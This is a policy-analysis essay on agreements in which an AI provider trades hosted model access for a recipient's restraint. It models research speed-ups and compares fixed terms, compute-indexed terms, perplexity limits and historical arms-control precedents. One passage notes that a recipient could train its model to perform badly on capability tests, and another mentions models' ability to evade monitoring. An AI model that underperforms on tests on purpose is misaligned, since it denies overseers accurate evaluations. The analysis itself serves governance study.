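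Current estimates of China's compute are much less accurate than this. If China's compute were at the top of ChinaTalk's range, 71% above the central estimate, research would be 27% faster than expected under Cobb-Douglas, even if the provider knew the research share exactly. A false report about the research share could cause a larger error. If a recipient claimed to use 20% of its compute for research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, but used 64%, its research would be 69% faster than the provider thought, even if the provider knew about every chip.

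## How long fixed access terms stay safe

During an agreement with fixed terms, the shared model, the recipient's algorithms and its stock of chips all change. The production function from the earlier examples can combine some of these changes to estimate roughly how long the terms stay safe.

### A two-year calculation

This example assumes that the recipient always gets the provider's current model. The labour speed-up is 4 at signing and doubles every year. The weights are again 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. The recipient's experiment compute either stays the same or grows by 30% a year. The table gives research speed as a multiple of its level before signing. The last column assumes that the provider will tolerate research up to three times as fast as before signing.

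| Elasticity and compute | At signing | After 1 year | After 2 years | Passes 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas), fixed | 2.14 | 3.14 | 4.59 | 11 months |
| σ = 1, growing | 2.14 | 3.53 | 5.82 | 8 months |
| σ = 0.5, fixed | 1.70 | 1.93 | 2.06 | never |
| σ = 0.5, growing | 1.70 | 2.41 | 3.33 | 20 months |

Under Cobb-Douglas, better agents more than double the recipient's research speed over two years, while 69% more compute raises it by only 27%. A provider that kept every new chip from the recipient would delay the limit by less than three months.

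Extra chips matter most at σ = 0.5, where compute is a strong bottleneck. Better agents alone could never raise research speed above 2.22, but with growing compute it passes 3 in less than two years. By then, 1% more compute makes research about 0.9% faster, twice the effect it had before access. A provider that believes in a strong compute bottleneck therefore has the most reason to watch the recipient's chip supply.

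If the provider is worried about one particular dangerous capability, the total research the recipient does over the term is a better guide than its speed on any given day. Under Cobb-Douglas, a recipient with fixed compute does as much research in the two years as it would have done in 6.4 years at its old pace. If its compute grows, the total is 7.4 years. At σ = 0.5, the totals are 3.8 years with fixed compute and 4.9 with growing compute.

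The weights apply to a recipient with roughly the same mix of researchers and chips as a leading company. If the recipient had a tenth as many chips per researcher, the Cobb-Douglas figures would not change. But at σ = 0.5, its research speed would be 1.09 at signing and 1.87 after two years of growing compute, and would not pass the limit of 3 for almost four years. The same terms could therefore stay within the limit for eight months or nearly four years, depending on the elasticity.

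### Which inputs anyone has measured

None of these inputs comes from a recipient with few chips. The starting speed-up of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported it for Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that figure at the time and guessed about 1.55 instead. Later, Kwa estimated a speed-up of 2.5 for Anthropic, and Cotra estimated 10.

The yearly doubling is an assumption, but there is some evidence to compare it with. Kwa reports that the code merged per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. Kwa's simplest model takes the square root of these figures, which gives labour speed-ups of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. From the first of these quarters to the third, the speed-up grew at a rate of 3.2-fold a year, but from the second to the third the rate was only 1.9-fold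 a year. These rates are a weak basis for a forecast because they come from only two quarterly changes.

Agents also took over more work during the summer. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. There is no simple way to convert this share into a labour speed-up, but the rise gives little reason to expect the growth to stop soon.

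The assumption that compute grows 30% a year is modest, since smuggling and Huawei's production could add about 50% to China's stock in a year, and world compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year. The next table shows how long research speed takes to pass 3 in the growing-compute case when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Change | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 20 months |
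| Speed-up at signing is 2.5 | 14 months | 23 months |
| Speed-up at signing is 10 | already passed | 17 months |
| Speed-up grows 3.2-fold a year | 5 months | 17 months |
| Compute grows 3.3-fold a year | 4 months | 6 months |

Kwa and Cotra disagree about the speed-up at signing. At σ = 0.5, their disagreement changes how long the terms stay safe by only six months. Under Cobb-Douglas, it decides whether the terms are safe for more than a year or unsafe from the first day. If the recipient's compute grows as fast as the world's, the limit falls within about six months in both cases.

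The weights are Greenblatt's judgement, and nobody has settled the value of σ. The limit of 3 is only an example, since no one knows which research speed would be dangerous. The calculation also leaves out several effects. The recipient would pass the limit sooner if its agents learned more from each experiment or if it moved chips from other uses into research, and later if many agents were hard to coordinate. Research speed in this formula measures effort rather than results, which become harder to get as researchers use up the easy ideas.

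### Simulations with constant compute

Models that follow AI progress over time can include the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The most detailed one with fixed compute is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts when AI becomes able to do all AI research, and simulates what happens if the company gets no more chips:

dS/dt = a · (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ · S^(1−β)

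S is the quality of AI software, C is experiment compute and a is a constant. Research labour, L, is proportional to S, because better software means more and better AI researchers. The exponent α is labour's weight, λ accounts for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r = λα/β is above 1. Forethought's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which gives r = 1.2.

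At the start, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Forethought guesses that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. If software quality had been doubling every three months, the next doubling would take about eleven days. Later doublings would be slightly quicker at first, but r falls as software approaches its physical limits. In the median case, progress starts to slow about a sixth of the way to those limits.

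Across many simulations, there was a chance of about 60% that three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that ten years would. (Forethought attributes half of recent progress to growing compute, so three years of overall progress means six years of progress in software.)

Forethought's estimate of r adjusts for fixed compute. Forethought started with a figure of 1.4 from image-recognition research and raised it to 4 to include gains in capability and improvements made after the main training run. It then reduced r to 1.7, because neither experiment compute nor the scale of available hardware would grow, and finally to 1.2, because returns should worsen over time. Fixed compute removes more than half of the estimated returns but leaves r above 1. Most of that reduction depends on two estimates of how fast image-recognition algorithms improved, which are weak evidence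 about language models. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

The results also depend on the Cobb-Douglas form. With equal weights and no allowance for duplicated work, 900 times as much labour makes research 30 times faster. At σ = 0.5, it would make research only twice as fast, and adding more labour would barely help. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find. The simulation therefore explores what would happen if compute were a weak bottleneck, but a provider cannot use it to determine whether that is the case.

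Other models with constant compute make different assumptions about experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiments out, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of its simulations. That result depends heavily on how quickly the compute needed to run AI labour falls. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The main model by Whitfill and colleagues leaves out research labour instead, and its progress always slows down when compute is constant. Chan and colleagues review this literature and call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

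In Forethought's simulation, the company can get more research labour only by improving its own software. A recipient with hosted access gets that labour from the provider, whose chips are not fixed. The recipient's labour can therefore grow even if its own research is going badly, and it can start growing when the deal is signed rather than only once AI can do all of the research.

### Frozen and rolling access

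Fixed terms can give the recipient frozen access, where it keeps using the model version named at signing, or rolling access, where it gets each new version as the provider releases it. A third option, close to what *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes, is to give the recipient each version after a set delay. The table shows how long each arrangement keeps research speed below 3 if the recipient's compute grows by 30% a year.

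| Access | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling | 8 months | 20 months |
| Rolling, one year behind | 17 months | 24 months |
| Frozen | 34 months | 38 months |

Freezing the model postpones the date when research speed reaches the limit by more than two years under Cobb-Douglas and by a year and a half at σ = 0.5. The two dates are then only four months apart, so the dispute over σ matters much less. If the recipient's compute is also fixed, research speed stays at 2.14 under Cobb-Douglas or 1.70 at σ = 0.5 and never reaches the limit. A one-year delay helps less, because the labour speed-up starts at 2 instead of 4 but still doubles every year.

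Progress may also slow under frozen access as ideas get harder to find. With Forethought's median values, a labour speed-up of 4 initially doubles the pace, so software quality doubles in six weeks instead of three months. If compute and the shared model then stay the same, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. After four doublings, or about eight months, the recipient is back at its original pace. Without the model, the same progress would have taken sixteen months, so the recipient has a head start of about eight months.

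Better algorithms could offset part of this slowdown by reducing the compute each experiment needs. In the same equation, progress would stop slowing if each doubling of software quality cut the compute needed per experiment by about 44%. This calculation may count some gains twice, because the historical data behind Forethought's estimates come from researchers who were already benefiting from such reductions.

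The labour speed-up can also grow while the model version stays fixed, because the recipient can build better tools around the model and learn which tasks to give it. If the agreement sets no limit on use, the recipient can also run more copies, so the provider would have to fix the number of copies and their speed along with the version.

The main weakness of frozen access is that it soon loses its value as a reward. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored about 10 points higher than its o1-mini, released in September 2024. By MIRI's estimates, a year later a developer with up-to-date methods could match the frozen version using between a sixtieth and a sixteenth of the original compute.

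Once the recipient can build or download an equally good model, the threat of losing access no longer deters it from breaking the deal. It is still bound by its promise of restraint but gets nothing for keeping it. In the game that Stafford and Trager studied, the leader keeps the laggard in the deal by sharing something new after each advance. Rolling access does the same, but each update speeds up the recipient's research. Frozen access is much safer for the provider in the first two years, but the recipient has more reason to leave as time passes.

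### The case for fixed terms

Fixed terms are simple to apply. If the agreement names a model version, a number of copies and a speed, the recipient can test whether it is getting them, and the provider can check its logs to see whether the recipient is using more. A recipient that has stopped developing its own advanced models also needs to plan several years ahead. It would be taking a large risk if the provider could reduce its access whenever an estimate changed.

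Fixed terms also leave less to dispute. Estimates of China's compute are so uncertain that the two governments might never agree on a figure, but under fixed terms they don't need one to know how much access is due. The recipient has no reason to hide chips to protect its access, though it may still want to hide them for other reasons, and inspectors still have to check the restraint it promised.

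A fixed agreement can also have an expiry date. In the calculation with growing compute, research speed after two years of frozen access is 2.71 under Cobb-Douglas and 2.48 at σ = 0.5, both within the limit. With rolling access, the agreement could last only about eight months under Cobb-Douglas, and few recipients would give up their own development for such a short guarantee.

Fixed limits on the recipient's research should be set in chips or operations, because a limit set as a share of its compute loosens as its stock grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months. In a closely related model, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates that a company that starts a year late can follow the same research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If a recipient's compute grew this fast, a limit of one eighth would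 allow as much research compute after one year as a limit of one half would have allowed at signing. Even a limit in chips weakens as AI improves. Both papers assume that research with the same compute becomes ten times as fast between the first AI that can automate coding and one that outperforms top human experts.

### Supercomputer export thresholds

In the 1990s, the United States tried to control a fast-moving technology with fixed numbers by restricting exports of powerful computers that could help design nuclear weapons or run military operations. Exporters needed a licence for any machine above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, records how the threshold changed.

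| Date of decision | Licence threshold, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 onwards are for civilian buyers in "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers faced lower limits until August 2000, when the government set the same limit for both groups. Between 1996 and 2002, the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold, doubling about every fifteen months.

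The government raised the limit mainly because ordinary computers kept getting faster. By 2004, new desktop machines ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the better ones would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule. American manufacturers also argued that foreign competitors would take any sales they lost. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of them performed at about that level.

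The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly found these reasons inadequate. GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* disputed the claim about foreign competition, finding that tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers and that American manufacturers had reported no lost sales there. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for the last increase concentrated on how widely available such computers were, although the law also required the president to assess what the faster machines would mean for national security.

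Higher thresholds left the government with much less to review. According to GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls*, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters took over much of the work of checking their customers. After two cases in which computers reached Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories without the required licences, Congress made exporters give advance notice of sales to tier 3 countries. GAO later reported that the government approved 4,092 machines for these countries from November 1997 to August 1999, and that only 141 of them needed a licence.

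The threshold also applied to single machines, while engineers were learning to link many small ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because people had already linked freely available parts into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. In January 2001, President Clinton wanted to end the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but the law required them. Supporters of the existing measure replied that an imperfect measure was better than none and that this one gave everyone a stable, common way to classify computers. The countries that coordinate such controls adopted a new measure in December 2005.

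The problem with clusters applies directly to AI chips, since a recipient can stay below a limit by spreading its rented compute over many sites. But fixed access terms become too loose as the shared model improves, whereas a fixed threshold for computers became too strict as ordinary machines improved. The threshold came to cover office computers that posed little danger, and manufacturers pressed the government to raise it. A recipient of model access has no reason to ask for stricter terms.

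The United States also set the thresholds by itself and could change them without the buyers' consent, whereas both parties to an access-for-restraint agreement would have to approve any change the agreement didn't already provide for. However, a provider can cut off access to a hosted model, while an exporter in the 1990s could not recall a computer it had shipped. A fast computer was also not enough for a weapons programme, because scientists needed secret data from real tests to simulate a nuclear explosion. An AI model can do some of the expert work itself, so a recipient's lack of expertise offers less protection than it did then.

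## Tying access terms to measured compute

Access terms indexed to a recipient's measured compute specify from the start how access will tighten, because the recipient would be very unlikely to agree to stricter terms once the deal was running. The recipient gets less help from the shared model as its compute grows, and more if its compute shrinks.

### What the rule has to specify

The parties first have to choose what to measure. Total compute is easier to measure than experiment compute, but tying access to it would cut off a recipient that built a data centre for its hospitals, even if it did no more AI research than before. Experiment compute is closer to what worries the provider.

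The parties also have to decide how often to measure compute. A recipient can rent chips within weeks, so a yearly count would come too late. The recipient could also end its rentals just before a count if it knew the date. A quarterly average, taken from job logs and rental bills, is harder to manipulate.

The provider can then adjust the model version, the amount of use or the permitted tasks. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could share all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A model provider could likewise offer every version older than six months, or every version below an agreed test score. Limits on use, such as the number of copies and their speed, work better for frequent changes because the provider can alter them in minutes and the recipient's staff can keep the tools they have built around one version. Limits on tasks are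 the most precise and the most intrusive, because the provider has to inspect requests in order to allow banking software but forbid training code.

Someone must also settle disputes over the figures. MIRI's draft treaty divides this job between a technical body and a council. If waiting would be a security risk, the technical body can immediately change compute thresholds, cluster sizes and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts 30 days unless the council objects. An access-for-restraint agreement could divide the job the same way, with technicians applying the schedule and a political body hearing appeals.

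### A sample schedule

Suppose the parties want to keep the recipient's research at no more than 2.4 times its speed before access. With the Cobb-Douglas function and the weights used earlier, the largest labour speed-up they can allow is

L = (2.4 / C^0.45)^(1/0.55)

where C is experiment compute as a multiple of its level at signing. Each 1% of extra compute therefore costs the recipient about 0.8% of its labour speed-up. The schedule below rounds the results into bands.

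| Measured experiment compute (signing = 100) | Labour speed-up allowed | Newest version available | AI research tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 125 | 4 | Six months old | Coding, analysis, planning experiments |
| 126 to 150 | 3.5 | Nine months old | Coding, analysis |
| 151 to 175 | 3.1 | One year old | Coding, analysis |
| 176 to 200 | 2.7 | One year old | Coding |
| Above 200 | 1 | One year old | None (other uses continue) |

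The provider would have to test each version to learn how many copies, running at what speed, produce a given labour speed-up. The terms limit versions and tasks mainly because a newer model that plans experiments might also make each experiment more informative, which the labour figure does not measure.

Suppose the recipient's experiment compute grows steadily and doubles in a year. Inspectors report it every three months, and new access terms start a month after each report. For simplicity, assume each report gives the compute level on the reporting date.

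| Month | Measured compute | Speed-up in force | Research speed | Research speed if the speed-up stayed at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 119 | 4 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 141 | 4 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 9 | 168 | 3.5 | 2.52 | 2.71 |
| 12 | 200 | 3.1 | 2.55 | 2.93 |

The recipient passes the limit of 2.4 in the fifth month because its terms always depend on an old measurement. Each cut brings research speed back to about 2.4, and it then rises until the next cut. Research speed peaks at 2.61 in month 13, just before the speed-up falls to 2.7. A provider could allow for the measurement delay by setting the bands for a limit about 9% lower than the one it wants.

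Indexing lowers research speed at the end of the year by only 13%, from 2.93 with a constant labour speed-up to 2.55. If the provider had let the speed-up double to 8, as in the earlier example of rolling access, research speed would have been 4.29. So most of the protection in the first year comes from limiting the speed-up at all, which a fixed agreement can also do. The same is true at σ = 0.5, where research speed is 2.49 with the indexed schedule, 2.76 with a constant speed-up and 3.40 with a doubled one. Indexing matters more later. After a second doubling of compute, a constant speed-up of 4 would give a research speed of 4 under Cobb-Douglas.

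Measuring compute relative to its level at signing cancels out a constant rate of undercounting. If inspectors always miss a quarter of the chips, the measured figure still doubles when the true one does. Undercounting distorts the index only if the missed share changes. But the recipient has a reason to inflate its compute at signing. It could rent 30% more chips for the baseline measurement and drop them afterwards, and a true doubling would then register as 154 instead of 200. A baseline averaged over the year before negotiations began would be harder to inflate.

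### Physical compute, effective compute or capability

The sample schedule counts physical compute, so its terms would not change if the recipient found better algorithms or its agents learned to run better experiments. An index of effective compute would count better algorithms, but the parties would have to agree on how fast algorithms improve. Under such an index, a recipient that never added a chip would pass 200 after 7.6 months if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, 4.6 months at sixfold and two months at sixtyfold. All three rates come from published estimates, so the choice of estimate would determine when the recipient lost its research access.

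The parties could end the dispute by writing one rate into the agreement, say sixfold a year, but part of the index would then depend only on the date, as under fixed terms with a timetable. A general rate would also be unfair to a recipient that has not learned the newest methods and too lenient for one that has found better ones.

Capability is a more direct measure of the danger than compute. Inspectors could test the recipient's own models and tighten access when the models' scores rose. However, the recipient could withhold its best model or train it to do badly on the tests. Testing also detects the danger late, because the recipient already has the model by the time it scores too high. A growing stock of chips gives some earlier warning.

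The agreement is meant to limit research speed, but nobody can measure that well enough for quarterly terms. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and still could not rule out either a 1.3-fold or a 3-fold acceleration. Every figure in the sample year lies between those two.

More indirect measures may be possible. Anthropic has proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Under hosted access, the provider would see part of the first measure in its own logs. Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies coordinate to slow down, so a baseline from before an agreement might be a poor guide to normal values under it.

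Using several indices makes cheating harder but also makes it more likely that an honest recipient will be wrongly accused. If each of three indices had a 5% chance of a false alarm every quarter, and the errors were independent, at least one false alarm would occur in 46% of years. A rule that cut access whenever any index crossed its threshold would therefore be too harsh. It would probably be best to use physical compute for the automatic part of the schedule and the other indices to decide when to revise the bands.

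### Pretraining loss as a basis for limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested an index that would register better algorithms without anyone having to estimate a rate. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure derived from a model's pretraining loss on text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln(pᵢ)

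perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Both more compute and better pretraining methods reduce the loss, so a limit on the loss would cover some of what a chip count misses.

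Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, accepting that competitors would learn from them. He proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two people from METR who welcomed the data. One thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to explain much of the recent acceleration.

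Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss ignores the reinforcement learning done after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A loss limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) also compares GPT-4o with o3, and attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning.

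According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although its models improved greatly in that time. Loss fell quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards. An agreement indexed to loss would have had almost no effect in the first period and a large effect in the second. Part of this pattern could come from the measurement, because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and changed how its models divide text into tokens during these years.

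Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse while keeping the model almost as useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. A subtler version might escape notice. Suppose a certain token makes up 1% of the text, and a model with a loss of 2.0 gives it a 10% probability wherever it occurs. If the developer trains the model to lower that probability to one in a million, the loss rises to about 2.12 and the perplexity rises by 12%, but the model remains nearly as useful.

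Auditors could read the training code and data, or retrain the model briefly to recover what the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice crude tricks. They are less sure that anyone could define gaming in harder cases, such as when a developer switches from next-token prediction to a different training objective.

The third objection is that if an agreement limited only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains models on thousands of artificial tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues add that developers would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Progress could then jump once the limit ended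 or a rival stole the methods.

The two scientists disagree less than this list suggests. Pachocki proposed limits on "perplexity and other measurements" and had himself named two problems, the neglect of later training and the difficulty of comparing companies. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues support even a limit on perplexity alone if a reasonable third party applies it, since the parties could improve the standard later.

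The first objection is more serious for an access-for-restraint agreement than for a pact among leading companies. A recipient usually distils the provider's model into one it has already pretrained. The recipient's model could become much better at coding while the loss measured after pretraining stayed the same, so the index would miss one of the main ways access helps the recipient.

### The AI diffusion rule

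The United States briefly had a rule that combined limits on countries' compute with a threshold for which models could be transferred abroad. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* was published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It set no national limit on advanced AI chips for close allies and allowed almost none for countries under an arms embargo. It allocated most other countries 790 million TPP (total processing performance) each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

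According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, officials would count shipments against each country's allocation from 1 January 2025 and publish the running total on a dashboard. The totals would have been easy to check, but a country could have held far more compute than its total showed. The count excluded chips that arrived earlier, small orders, and chips owned by data centre companies with a special authorisation, which had their own allocations. An access agreement that reused export records would have to add all of these chips, as well as smuggled and rented ones.

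BIS said its three-year plan would give industry predictability, but it set no allocations for later years because security needs and the AI industry were changing. Officials would have decided those numbers later. A recipient that has given up its own AI development would find such discretion harder to accept than even a strict formula.

The model threshold came closer to true indexing. The rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains, it exempted models whose weights anyone could download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the threshold rose whenever someone released a stronger open model. This was sensible, because requiring a licence to export a model weaker than one anyone can already download protects nobody.

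The threshold moved only in that direction. As algorithms improve, a threshold meant to catch dangerous models has to fall. Judging by the figures Kaplan disclosed, the rule would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. An index that follows open models measures what a recipient can get without the deal. An access agreement could use this index as a floor, promising that the recipient will always have at least the equivalent of the best open model. Another measure would set the ceiling.

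The rule left no evidence on whether allocations of this kind work, because a change of government ended it within four months, before companies had to comply with most of it on 15 May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement.

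### Why a recipient might hide chips or refuse

Under an indexed agreement, each chip the recipient declares can reduce its access. Suppose a recipient has doubled its experiment compute but reports an index of only 125. It keeps a labour speed-up of 4 instead of 2.7, and its research goes 2.93 times as fast as before the deal instead of 2.36, a gain of 24%. The change is larger at the edge of the last band, where a recipient at 200 that adds one more point loses all use of the model for AI research and its research speed falls by 42%. A formula that reduced access smoothly would remove this temptation to hide the last few chips.

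The threat of suspension can offset the gain from hiding chips. If inspectors catch the recipient at the end of a quarter and the provider suspends research access for the next year, hiding chips for that quarter is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about 14%. With a one-quarter suspension, that threshold rises to 57%. These figures assume that a suspended recipient goes back to working without AI. A recipient that has distilled a good model of its own loses less, so the suspension has to be longer or the inspections better. The agreement could also let the recipient declare hidden chips without punishment before an inspection, so that an early mistake doesn't commit it to more hiding.

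A recipient could also refuse the deal. World compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so a recipient that merely kept pace would pass 200 in seven months and lose its research access. Few recipients would sign on those terms. If the parties instead indexed access to the recipient's share of world compute, the recipient would keep a speed-up of 4, but after a year its research would be 3.7 times as fast as before access, well beyond the limit. The parties could compromise by agreeing on a path for chip purchases at signing and tightening access only if the recipient exceeds that path. The provider would then know in advance how much growth it was accepting.

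### How a provider could abuse the adjustment

The provider can misuse an index without falsifying anything. If the parties took ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's compute as the baseline and the provider later switched to the top of ChinaTalk's range, the index would rise to 171 even if China had added no chips. Under the sample schedule, that would cut the labour speed-up from 4 to 3.1. The parties therefore have to agree on an estimation method as well as a baseline, and use the same method each time.

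A provider's government could also cause the growth in a recipient's compute. Under the January 2026 export rule, the United States could approve the sale of several hundred thousand H200s to China, and an American provider could then reduce China's access to its models because China's compute had grown. Arguably, chips licensed by the provider's government should not count against the recipient, or the recipient should be able to find out how the chips would affect its access before it buys them.

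Indexed terms also give a provider an excuse to stop rewarding a recipient it no longer fears, the same problem that makes cash deals fail in Stafford and Trager's model. A provider that controlled the index could do this without openly breaking its promise. Several protections seem easy to add. An inspectorate that neither side controls could produce the figures. The deal could limit reductions in access to one band per quarter unless there is a breach, and keep the old terms in force if a figure arrived late. The recipient could also run agreed test tasks to check that the provider had not quietly slowed the model down.

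### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers is a useful precedent because its negotiators faced the same problem of counting machines that were improving. They wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months, so that other countries would have time to respond. The deal's limits are based on this target, which does not appear in the text.

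Producing that much material from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. An IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, does a little under one SWU a year. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* records that Iran limited itself to 5,060 of them at its main plant, Natanz, for ten years:

5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years

A 300-kilogram limit on low-enriched uranium kept Iran from starting much closer to having enough material for a nuclear weapon. The remaining centrifuges at Natanz, about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2ms, went into storage there under International Atomic Energy Agency supervision.

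A limit on the number of centrifuges would have achieved little if Iran had replaced them with better ones. With centrifuges five times as productive, 5,060 machines would need less than three months. The negotiators therefore limited research as well. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, notes that Iran could work on four advanced models, but could test the two newest in significant numbers only after eight and a half years. A more efficient algorithm similarly increases what a fixed stock of chips can do. Limits on research are easier to verify for centrifuges than for algorithms, because inspectors can see a cascade of centrifuges running, while a better training method can exist as a few lines of code.

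The Iran deal's limits loosened on set dates, regardless of events. Under *Annex I*, which contains the nuclear commitments, most periods ran from Implementation Day, when inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required first steps. An access agreement's periods could similarly begin only after inspectors had measured the recipient's baseline. The Bipartisan Policy Center worried about what would follow the expiry dates, because the deal allowed Iran to begin replacing its IR-1 centrifuges with much faster ones after ten years. Iran would then have needed less time to build a bomb, even if it had kept every promise.

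The deal also gave a joint commission, ministers and an advisory board about 35 days in total to resolve a complaint. If they failed, the complaining country could go to the UN Security Council. Under a procedure called snapback, the old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no country could use its veto to protect Iran from the sanctions.

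The United States, on the provider's side, broke the exchange first. It left in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. According to the article *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, US sanctions cut Iran off from international finance and made the deal's economic promises worthless. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany did not trigger snapback until August 2025, and Iran declared the deal over that October. They likely waited partly because snapback was all or nothing, so using it meant giving up what was left of the deal. A provider of hosted models can use smaller penalties, such as moving the recipient down one band for a month.

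### Review, suspension and expiry

The Iran deal also set a ministerial review every two years. That is too slow for AI: two estimates of the labour speed-up at Anthropic, only four months apart, were 2.5 and 10. A review every six months, and before each new model version, could update the formula's weights and bands, while the index would account for changes in compute between reviews. If the parties could not agree on an update, the recipient would keep its current version. Neither side would lose what it had, and the provider would not have to share a stronger model under an outdated formula.

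Automatic suspension suits hosted models better than almost anything earlier agreements controlled, because the provider can stop access within minutes and restore it just as fast. A wrongly suspended recipient loses some weeks of use, which the provider can make up later, but research that a cheating recipient does while diplomats argue cannot be undone. This is a reason to suspend research use first and hear the appeal afterwards, provided that the trigger is definite, such as a refused inspection or an undeclared cluster. One failed automatic check should only start an investigation, since even an honest recipient would fail some.

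The parties can also let access end by default, so that the provider can stop it by declining to renew, without having to prove a breach. The interim agreement that preceded the Iran deal, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, lasted six months and was "renewable by mutual consent". Its parties renewed it several times before the full deal replaced it. In the earlier calculation with rolling access, research passed three times its original speed after eight months under Cobb-Douglas, so a six-month term would have ended before then.

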